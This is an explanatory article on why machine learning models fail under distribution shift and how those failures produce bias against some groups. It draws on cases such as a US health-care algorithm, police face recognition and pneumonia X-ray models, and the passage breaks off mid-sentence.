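# Why machine learning models fail outside their training data, and how those failures produce bias

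## Failing outside the training data, and when that is bias

A supervised machine learning model is a function that takes an input, such as an X-ray or a loan application, and predicts an outcome, such as a fracture or a default. Developers collect examples with known outcomes, and a computer searches for the function that best fits them. The resulting model often works well on new cases that resemble the examples and worse on people, places or conditions that were rare or missing in them. When accuracy drops more for some social groups than for others, the disparity is one form of algorithmic bias.

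### Training on an average, testing on the source

Let X stand for the input, Y for the outcome and f for the model. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake; in the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. For n training examples the average loss is

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and training means adjusting the numbers inside f until that average is as low as the procedure can bring it. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM); average-loss training is a plainer name for it. The average is a stand-in. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, explains, developers would like to minimise the expected loss over a whole population, but they only ever have a sample. The substitution makes sense if each example is an independent draw from the population of interest. In the notation of *Bridging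 Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), the draws come from one domain, and the fitted model may do much worse in another. A domain is one setting that data come from, such as a hospital, a country or a type of camera. The population behind the training data is the source, and the population on which people later use the model is the target.

Developers usually check a model by setting aside some labelled examples before training and scoring the finished model on them. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples. It is also precise: with 10,000 held-out examples and a measured error of 6%, the true error in the source very probably lies within half a percentage point of that figure. But the held-out examples come from the source, so the precision concerns the source alone. (Data with the same probability distribution as the training data are in-distribution;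 data with a different one are out-of-distribution.)

Source data alone cannot guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a model that classifies pictures of cats and dogs. Suppose the target contains the same pictures in the same proportions, but with every label reversed, so that "cat" now means dog. A model with a perfect held-out score on the source would be wrong every time, and no test on source data could distinguish this target from one where nothing had changed. The example is contrived, but any claim about a target rests on some assumption about how it relates to the source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the theory of out-of-distribution prediction as a way to state, test and exploit such assumptions.

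The textbook also describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, because the students differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Researchers use the term shortcuts for such cues, which predict the outcome in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The classifier's high score would have been a poor guide to its accuracy in a clinic, where the sick and the healthy are both older men.

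Still, models that do better on the source often do better on the target as well, which is why people rely on the source score. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an exception in models trained on images of handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label, then tested on digits where the correlation was weaker. Source and target accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, the models that scored higher on the source scored lower on the target.

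*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) later tested several kinds of image network, all with held-out accuracy between 88% and 95%. It measured how useful each network's internal features were for recognising classes of object that were not in its training set. Conventional measures on the source data predicted this only weakly. The narrow range of scores may explain some of that weakness, and recognising new classes is harder than doing the old task in a new hospital. But developers choosing between finished models often face a similarly narrow range.

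### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the source and the target in P(X, Y), the joint probability of inputs and outcomes. That probability splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y given X) = P(Y) · P(X given Y).

Most of the standard kinds of shift come from changing one factor while the other stays fixed. Authors have used the names for these shifts inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected definitions of "covariate shift" that contradict one another. The definitions below follow the more common usage.

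Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y given X) stays the same. Suppose developers train a model to predict hip fractures using data from a town full of young families, and a retirement town then buys the model. Seventy-five-year-olds are much more common in the second town, but a seventy-five-year-old with a given medical history has the same risk of fracture in both.

Under prevalence shift (also called label shift or prior probability shift), P(Y) changes but P(X given Y) does not. For example, flu is more common in January than in July, but its symptoms are the same. Suppose a model flags 80% of coughing patients who have flu and 10% of those who do not. If 30% of coughing patients have flu in January and 5% have it in July, the model's flags are correct 77% of the time in January but only 30% of the time in July.

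Under concept shift, P(Y given X) itself changes, so the same input goes with a different outcome. The textbook's example is the name for soft drinks, which varies by region in the United States. The correct label for a picture of the same drink is "soda" in one place and "pop" in another.

In subpopulation shift, the share of the population in each group G, P(G), changes, while the distribution within each group, P(X, Y given G), stays the same. A group is a part of the population that shares an attribute such as sex, skin tone, region or hospital. For example, a company might train a speech recogniser on calls in which one caller in ten has a Scottish accent, then install it in a Glasgow office where nine in ten have one.

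The kinds of shift overlap more than their formulas imply. The flu example shows that prevalence shift also changes P(Y given X), and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes this in its table of shifts. By convention, this change does not count as concept shift, because the change in P(Y) accounts for all of it. Subpopulation shift may look like any of the others to someone who has not recorded the groups. Several factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside as both rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. The claim that they are rarer looks doubtful, since a new hospital can easily have both older patients and different diagnostic habits.

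### New inputs and a new mix of old ones

Shifts of any of these kinds can also be divided by whether the target's domains appear in the source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treats a population as a mixture of domains, P = Σ q_d · P_d, where q_d is the share of domain d. In one setting, the target domains have a share of zero in the source, such as a hospital that contributed no slides. In the other, every target domain appears in the source and only the shares differ.

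A new domain may contain the same kinds of input as the old ones. The patients of a sixth hospital, for example, may look much like those of the first five. Strictly speaking, a model extrapolates only when the target contains inputs that had zero probability in the source, as when a model trained only on photographs of cats has to classify cartoons. The source data then give no direct evidence about the right answer, so the model's output depends on whatever its design and training happen to imply for such inputs. When only the mix of inputs changes, the source data do contain evidence, though perhaps not much, and developers can test the model on each part of the mix before they deploy it. The two cases are not sharply separated, because a target domain may be present in the training set at a very low frequency, as Koh and colleagues point out.

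A change of mix can do a lot of damage by itself. Take training data that are 95% group A and 5% group B, and a model that errs on 5% of cases from A and 25% of cases from B. Its average error in the source is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%.

If the same model is used on a population where the groups are equal in number, its average error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%. The model's individual predictions and the people within each group are unchanged, so the increase comes entirely from the change in group proportions. A held-out test would have measured an error of 6%, which is correct for the source population.

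The example also shows that training to minimize average loss can favor a model that does much worse on the smaller group. Suppose a second model has an error of 6% on A and 10% on B. Its source average is 6.2%, so a developer who goes by the average would reject it. If the groups were equal in size, however, its error would be 8%, compared with 15% for the first model. With the source shares, one percentage point of error on A counts as much as nineteen points on B. The first model has the lower average only when B makes up less than 6.25% of the population.

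### Three meanings of "bias"

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and arguments about "biased models" often slide between them.

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which does not average out as data accumulate. A common source is selection. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of social scientists who over-sample students at their own university because students are easy to reach. If a population is half group A and half group B, a sample that is 95% group A gives a biased estimate of a model's error on that population, however large the sample grows.

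Inductive bias is what leads a learner to choose one function among the many that fit the data equally well. A straight line and a wiggly curve can pass through the same points, and a procedure that returns the line has an inductive bias towards lines. Having an inductive bias is not a defect. The no-free-lunch theorems, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reviews, imply that learning is impossible without one, because the data alone don't determine the correct outputs for unobserved inputs.

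Newspapers use "bias" in the social sense. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* defines algorithmic bias as differences in a model's results or performance that may lead to different allocations or outcomes between subgroups. The reference to allocations and outcomes matters because it ties bias to what happens to people.

A failure under distribution shift counts as social bias when it harms some groups more than others. If a hospital replaces its scanners and the model's error rate rises from 5% to 12% for every group of patients, with the same kinds of mistake in each, the model has failed without becoming biased in this sense. If the error rate instead stays at 5% for men but rises to 19% for women, the model has both failed and become biased.

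### Measuring the inequality

The simplest measure is the fairness gap, the difference between groups in a chosen error rate. In the example with groups A and B, it is 20 percentage points in both the source and the target with equal groups, so the inequality existed before any shift, and the change of mix only made it visible in the average. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 75% in both places. Koh and colleagues use this kind of score for a model that classifies land use from satellite images. Their 2020 baseline correctly classified 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, so its worst-group score was 32.8%.

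Overall error can hide a difference in kind. Two groups may both have a 10% error rate, with missed diagnoses making up most of one and false alarms most of the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, therefore proposed equalised odds, which separates the two. Writing Ŷ for the prediction, it requires for any two groups a and b that

P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, G = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

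The condition requires true positive rates (y = 1) and false positive rates (y = 0) to be equal across groups. A model that is accurate only on the majority violates it. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, but can violate a rule that only requires equal rates of positive predictions.

Calibration by group conditions on the prediction instead. For example, in each group, about 30% of the people to whom the model gives a probability of 30% should have the outcome. In general, P(Y = 1 given score r, G = a) = r for every score r and group a.

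The two conditions can conflict, even though each seems like a minimum requirement. Suppose the two months in the flu example are instead two groups, with 30% prevalence in one and 5% in the other. If the model flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both groups, equalised odds holds exactly. But a flagged person has a 77% chance of having flu in the first group and a 30% chance in the second, so no single probability attached to the flag can be right for both. This difference comes from prevalence alone, which is why a shift can change one fairness measure without changing another. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that when only prevalence changes within groups, a model that satisfied equalised odds in the source still does so in the target, but its positive predictions may no longer be equally reliable across groups.

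### A bias that needed no shift

All these measures treat the recorded outcome Y as the truth. If Y is a poor stand-in for what matters, and a poorer one for some groups than for others, a model can score well on these measures and still do harm. A well-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

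Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients received less care for the same needs, so with the same number of chronic illnesses they generated $1,801 less in costs per year. A more accurate cost model would have kept the bias, because the cost differences were real. In a simulation that removed the health gap at equal scores, the Black share of patients above the automatic enrollment threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

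An experiment in the same study makes distribution shift unlikely as the main explanation, though it could have played a part because the developers had trained the algorithm on national data. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on a random two-thirds of the hospital's own data and tested them on the remaining third, so the training and test data came from the same population. The models differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

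*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* classifies the case as label bias, the use of a biased proxy in place of the ideal outcome. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the decisive problem was letting cost represent need, not model bias in the conventional sense. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but under either description, adding more hospitals to the training data would not have made cost a measure of need.

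The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own data from 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that changed only the label, replacing cost with an index of cost and health. The sample, inputs and training process stayed the same. At equal risk scores, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

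## Groups that are scarce or absent in the training data

Unlike the model that selected patients for extra care, some models predict a sound label but still do worst on the people with the fewest training examples. The shortage is often why, but models sometimes do well on scarce groups and badly on plentiful ones, so a low count alone is weak evidence of the cause.

### How few examples raise a group's error

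Suppose two clinics use different machines for the same blood test, and one machine reads higher by a constant amount. A developer wants to predict a patient's reading from age and weight, which have the same effect at both clinics:

y = β·x + c_g + random noise,

where β holds the shared effects and c_g is the offset of clinic g. Patients from either clinic help to estimate β, but only clinic A's patients carry information about c_A. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, work out what this means for an ordinary least-squares fit. The expected squared error on group g is

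σ² · (1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n_g the number of training examples from the group, n the total number and d the number of inputs. With 4 patients from clinic A, the imprecise offset adds 25% to the unavoidable error. With 400 patients it adds 0.25%.

That calculation gives each clinic its own offset. If the developer leaves the clinic out of the inputs, the model has a single offset for all patients, and training sets it to the value that minimizes the average loss. If the true offsets are 10 units apart, 95% of the patients come from clinic B, and the patients are otherwise alike, the shared offset lands 0.5 units from B's true value and 9.5 units from A's. Training on ten times as many patients in the same proportions would not change it.

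If the training data includes no patients from clinic A, predictions for that clinic are off by the full 10 units. Leaving A out would have done no harm if the two machines had been identical. The harm to a missing group depends on how much it differs from the others in ways that matter for the prediction, and in some experiments leaving a group out did no harm.

### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates these effects by applying a standard statistical decomposition to each group. If a developer drew many training sets of the same size from the same source and trained a model on each, the models' predictions for any one person would scatter around a typical value, called the main prediction. The best possible prediction is the one that someone who knew all the true probabilities would make from the same inputs.

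Noise is the error of that best possible prediction. It exists because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias (in the statistical sense) is the loss from the main prediction's distance to the best possible one. Variance is the loss from the scatter of individual models around the main prediction. For squared error, averaged over the members of group a,

error_a = N_a + B_a + V_a,

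and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

A similar formula holds when the loss counts wrong answers, except that the terms are weighted. Scatter can lower this kind of error, because when the main prediction on a yes-or-no question is wrong, a model that differs from it is right.

In the clinic example, the imprecise estimate of c_A is variance and the compromise offset is bias. More examples from the same source reduce variance but do little about bias. Reducing bias takes a more flexible model, an input that distinguishes the groups, or a different mix of examples. More examples can't reduce noise, so developers have to measure something new about each person. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected errors on both unless developers obtain such new information or accept more bias or variance than the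 best possible predictor has, which makes some people's predictions worse than they could be.

Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data, but bias and noise are difficult to tell apart when there are many inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each group's error at several training-set sizes n and fitted a curve of the form α·n^(−β) + δ. The floor δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, from noise and bias combined. Their simulation showed that estimates of δ from small samples are unreliable.

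They tried the method on three datasets in 2018, and scarcity played a different part in each.

A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) used US census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%, but curves fitted to the results implied that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Overall error was higher for men, even though they made up two-thirds of the dataset. One estimate put the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, so men's incomes may have been harder to predict.

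Researchers trained a logistic regression to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, using the clinical notes from each patient's first 48 hours. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients, although they made up only about 3% of the total and white patients made up 71%. Some gaps between ethnic groups narrowed as the training set grew. Among cancer patients, however, error ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups, and the researchers estimated that more notes of the same kind would not help. They recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

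Scarcity had its clearest effect when models predicted reviewers' ratings of books from the text of their reviews. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were about books by women, and the squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that up to the full 1,939. The error on women's books fell steeply. Since only the count changed, this is direct evidence that scarcity caused the gap. But the error fell far below the error on men's books, so the two sets of reviews probably differed in some other way too.

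### How error falls as a group grows

Chen and colleagues' curve treats each group on its own. Rolf and colleagues add a term for what a group gains from everybody else's data:

risk_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g.

Risk is the expected loss on new cases from group g. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce, like the uncertainty about clinic A's offset. Here σ_g² is a fitted constant, no longer the noise variance. The second term is error that examples from any group can reduce, like the uncertainty about the effect of age. The exponents p and q set how quickly each kind of error falls as examples are added, and δ_g is the error that remains however many there are. At n_g = 0 the first term is infinite, which is not a sensible prediction for an absent group. Rolf and colleagues apply the formula only above some minimum group size.

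Take p = q = 0.5, σ² = 3, τ² = 1 and δ = 0.05 for both groups, and a training set of 10,000 with 400 examples from the small group. Its risk is

3/√400 + 1/√10,000 + 0.05 = 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.21.

For the group with the other 9,600 examples, the first term is 0.03 and the risk is about 0.09. Suppose the developer can collect 1,200 more examples. If all of them come from the small group, its risk falls from 0.21 to about 0.13. If they follow the existing proportions, only 48 come from the small group and its risk falls to 0.20. If they all come from the large group, the small group's risk stays at 0.21 and the large group's risk falls by about 0.002.

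Under this model, with equal constants for all groups, a developer who cares only about average accuracy should still sample small groups at more than their share of the population. Average risk is lowest when group g's share of the training set is proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. If the small group is 4% of the population in the example, the best training set of 10,000 contains about 11% from that group. Moving from proportional sampling to that mix lowers the small group's risk from 0.21 to 0.15, and the population average only slightly, from 0.0954 to 0.0941.

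Rolf and colleagues compared the formula with five real datasets in 2021 and found that the exponents varied widely. For animal photographs in a dataset that also contained vehicles, p was about 0.47, so ten times as many animal pictures would remove two-thirds of the first term. For women in the census income data, p was about 0.02, so ten times as many women would remove only 4% of it. Most of the improvement in the census data came from the total number of people, which fits Chen and colleagues' result on the same data. Several combinations of constants fit about equally well, so the exact values are unreliable.

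The same researchers also tested whether a developer who can't rebalance a dataset can compensate by upweighting, or counting each error on the scarce group more heavily during training. They fixed the number of training examples, varied each group's share from none to all, and trained with and without upweighting. Average error on the animal and vehicle photographs rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. On photographs of skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Upweighting helped most at these extremes, but less than a better mix of data did.

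The composition of the training data affected average error much less in the other three datasets (book ratings, online-course completion and income). Across the middle range of group shares, average error barely changed in any dataset, even when the errors of individual groups changed considerably. Upweighting had almost no effect on the course-completion and income models, and it made the book-rating model worse.

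### Face analysis and face recognition

The researchers controlled the training data in the book-review experiment, but outsiders who test a commercial system usually cannot. This limits what the best-known evidence on scarcity can establish.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by skin type. The products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A plausible cause was a scarcity of darker-skinned faces in the training data, since lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two public face datasets. Buolamwini and Gebru could not confirm this because the companies' own training data were private.

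In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions of their products. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. According to Rolf and colleagues, companies responded to the audit by selectively collecting additional data, which often improved their overall accuracy too. This is better evidence than the original audit that scarce data caused the errors, but it is not an experiment, because a new version of a product can differ from the old one in more than its training data.

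Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the software that UK police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory searched for the faces of 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 images, split roughly evenly between Asian, Black and White men and women. The software gives each candidate a similarity score, and officers see only the candidates whose scores meet a threshold.

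At a threshold of 0.8, the software found 99% of the people who were in the database. When a person was not in the database, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but the software then found only 87% of the Black volunteers in the database, compared with 91% of White and 98% of Asian volunteers. The choice of threshold has been contentious. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

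The database was balanced, so a shortage of any group's photographs in it cannot explain the difference. The laboratory did not examine the training data, which may have had such a shortage. The software was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates it to 2020 and reports that the vendor has updated it several times since.

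The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports its results on the same images. Over a range of thresholds, the algorithm made no mistakes for any group. Differences between groups appeared only outside that range, such as at a very strict threshold, where it found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of White and 92.5% of Black volunteers. Large gaps are therefore avoidable on photographs like these, which were generally of good quality.

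Police often have only low-quality images. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested the effect of degrading images of synthetic faces. As image quality fell, group differences in false matches shrank, but differences in missed matches grew, to the disadvantage of women and of Black and Asian people. Poor image quality can therefore widen a gap between groups even when the training data stays the same.

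Results from 2026 still show differences in error rates between demographic groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) measured how often systems mistook photographs of two different people for the same person. In one system, the rate was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces as for White faces. In seven openly available systems, the highest group's rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest on ordinary photographs. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports continuing differences in the US standards agency's tests. In Britain, the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that the police algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026),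 which relays a Guardian article. These results establish that error rates differ between groups, but not that scarcity in the training data is the cause.

### Satellite images of Africa

The satellite model in the WILDS benchmark, which did worst on Africa, looks at first like a plain case of scarcity, because Africa had far fewer training images than Asia, Europe or the Americas. But Koh and colleagues also tested the model on held-out images from the training period, 2002 to 2013. Their 2021 results, which differ slightly from the 2020 figures, were:

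| Test images from | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013 | 69.1% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 58.4% | 69.9% |
| 2016–2018 | 32.3% | 55.7% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 59.1% |

Africa was among the regions with the best results on older images. Oceania had the fewest training images but the best results in both periods, so the number of images per region cannot explain the gap. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and land use in Oceania resemble those of regions with plenty of data, whereas Africa is more distinctive and may have changed more over the period. The African images also have a different mix of categories, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities.

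The researchers then replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, keeping the total the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. Because this experiment changed the training data, it shows that the lack of recent images caused a good part of the failure. The scarce group was closer to "Africa after 2013", which had no images in the original training set, than to Africa as a whole.

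Continents may be too broad a unit. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same data by country or region, because conditions vary so much within a continent. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, found a similar problem in a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Combinations of age and race revealed large differences in error that neither attribute showed alone. They propose estimating the highest average loss among all subpopulations above a chosen size, such as 5% of the data, so that nobody has to list the groups in advance.

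### Collecting more data from the group

When scarcity is the cause, the direct remedy is to collect more examples from that group, but this quickly gets expensive. With p = 0.5, halving the part of the error that depends on the group's own examples takes four times as many of them, and quartering it takes sixteen times as many. When p is close to zero, as for women in the income data, the money is better spent on something else.

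A small pilot sample can help developers decide what mix of groups to train on, though not very reliably. Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitted their formula, and used it to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average this gave a lower worst-group error than equal or proportional sampling, without raising the overall error. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new training set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

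Extra data does not correct faulty labels, and it can also make a model worse. One of the studies that supplied the skin-lesion images contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues removed that study's images, the probability that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one in the remaining studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

Rolf and colleagues warn that targeting a scarce group for data collection can subject it to undue surveillance or bypass its consent. Its members may have good reasons to stay out of the dataset, particularly when the finished system will help the police identify them. Better accuracy protects them from false matches but also makes them easier to track.

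The UK police evaluation shows how much easier it is to obtain data without asking for consent. Its 401 volunteers were actors, extras and police cadets who gave informed consent. Another 180,000 or so images, of about 116,000 people, came from the Metropolitan Police's custody files. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted.

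## Shortcuts: cues that predict the outcome only in the training data

More data from the same sources does not remove a shortcut. The start-up's blood test would have had the same flaw with ten times as many patients and students. Models use shortcuts because shortcuts lower the average loss on the training data. A shortcut can do this whenever the core features, whose relation to the outcome holds across settings, do not fully determine the outcome.

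### Why minimising average loss favours a shortcut

Suppose half the patients in a training set have a disease, and a sign of the disease is visible on 80% of diseased scans and 20% of healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign multiplies the odds of disease by 80/20 = 4, from even to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

Now suppose that most of the diseased patients came from one hospital, where technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of each scan. The marker also appears on 80% of diseased scans and 20% of healthy ones, and within each class it is unrelated to the sign. Its presence multiplies the odds by 4, and its absence multiplies them by 20/80 = ¼. For a patient with the sign but without the marker, the odds are

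1 × 4 × ¼ = 1,

so the model gives a probability of 50%. That is correct in the source, where half of such patients are ill. At a new hospital where the marker is equally common on diseased and healthy scans, its absence carries no information, and the right figure is 80%. The model also overrates patients who have both the sign and the marker, at 94% instead of 80%.

Developers often train such models to minimise the average logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A model that uses only the sign has an average loss of 0.50 at either hospital. Adding the marker lowers the loss to 0.37 at the source hospital, so training favours the model that uses both. At the new hospital, that model has a loss of 0.65, hardly better than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50%.

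If the sign were enough to diagnose every case, a model could bring the loss to zero using the sign alone, and the marker could not lower it further. Even then, networks often use shortcuts because of how they are built and trained.

### Core, attribute and class

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, generalise this calculation. They treat an input x as a set of core features, x_core, plus attributes, a, which are not specific to the outcome. A marker, a background or a patient's sex can be an attribute. Bayes' theorem then gives

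P(y given x) = [P(x_core given y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a given y, x_core) / P(a given x_core)] · P(y).

The first factor is the core term, the second is the attribute term and the last is the class term. For the patient with the sign but no marker, they are 1.6, 0.625 and 0.5, and the product is 0.5. At the new hospital the attribute term is 1, and the product is 0.8. Yang and colleagues assume that the core term is the same in source and target, so that any change comes from the other two. (Strictly, P(x_core) also changes with prevalence.)

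They distinguish four basic types of shift, and many datasets contain more than one.

A spurious correlation occurs when an attribute, such as the hospital marker, is correlated with the outcome in the source data but not in the target data. A model that relies on the marker harms patients who break the pattern. It misses sick patients who have no marker and raises false alarms about healthy patients who have one.

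In attribute imbalance, one value of an attribute is much rarer than another in the training data. Nadis, in *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment*, gives the example of a dataset with 100 men diagnosed with pneumonia for every woman, where a model would probably detect the disease better in men. The reason depends on how many of the healthy patients are women. If women are just as rare among them, sex doesn't predict pneumonia, and the model does worse on women only because it has few examples of them to learn from. If half the healthy patients are women, knowing that a patient is a woman divides the odds of pneumonia by about 50, so the model can also use sex as a shortcut.

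Class imbalance means that one outcome is much rarer than another. If the training data has 1,000 healthy patients for every sick one, a sign that multiplies the odds of disease by 4 raises its probability to only 0.4%. That estimate may be right for the population the data came from, but it is far too low for a group in which the disease is common.

The problem of attribute generalisation arises when an attribute value is missing entirely from the training data. Suppose the dataset has no women with pneumonia. If it includes healthy women, the attribute term for a woman with pneumonia is zero, so the best-fitting model rules out the disease in women. If it includes no women at all, the term is 0/0, and the training data don't determine what the model should predict for women.

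### Waterbirds

The hospital marker is hypothetical, but researchers have built datasets that work similarly. The best known is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They placed birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but 50% of the test images, according to *Agree to Disagree* (2022). Bird type and background together define four groups. The largest group has 3,498 of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56.

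After ordinary training, which minimises average loss, the network classified every training image correctly. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. It had probably memorised the exceptions in the training set without learning to ignore the background.

Poor accuracy on the smallest group barely lowers the average, because researchers weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) explains. That group counts for only 1.2% of the average.

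Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap in text. Their model judged whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another. In the training data, words such as "never" were strongly associated with contradiction because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences tended to use them in contradictions. The model's accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% in the worst group.

Waterbirds has since become a standard but narrow test for remedies. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest groups without changing the task, and the worst-group accuracy of one leading method fell by about 34.7%. A good score may therefore depend partly on which birds are in those groups.

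### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a naturally occurring version of the hospital marker. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, but only 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans.

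Each model's score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model trained on scans from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from those two sources, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

This drop is mostly due to the first figure, which overstated the model's performance. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. When tested on each hospital separately, so that recognizing the hospital couldn't help, the trained model had an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It did no worse at Indiana than at the two hospitals it was trained on.

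A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right, but removing them would not have hidden the hospital, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it. Training at a single hospital would not have avoided the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable scan came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

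That a network can recognise a hospital does not prove that a pneumonia model uses the information. Zech and colleagues tested this by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which they varied only where the pneumonia cases came from:

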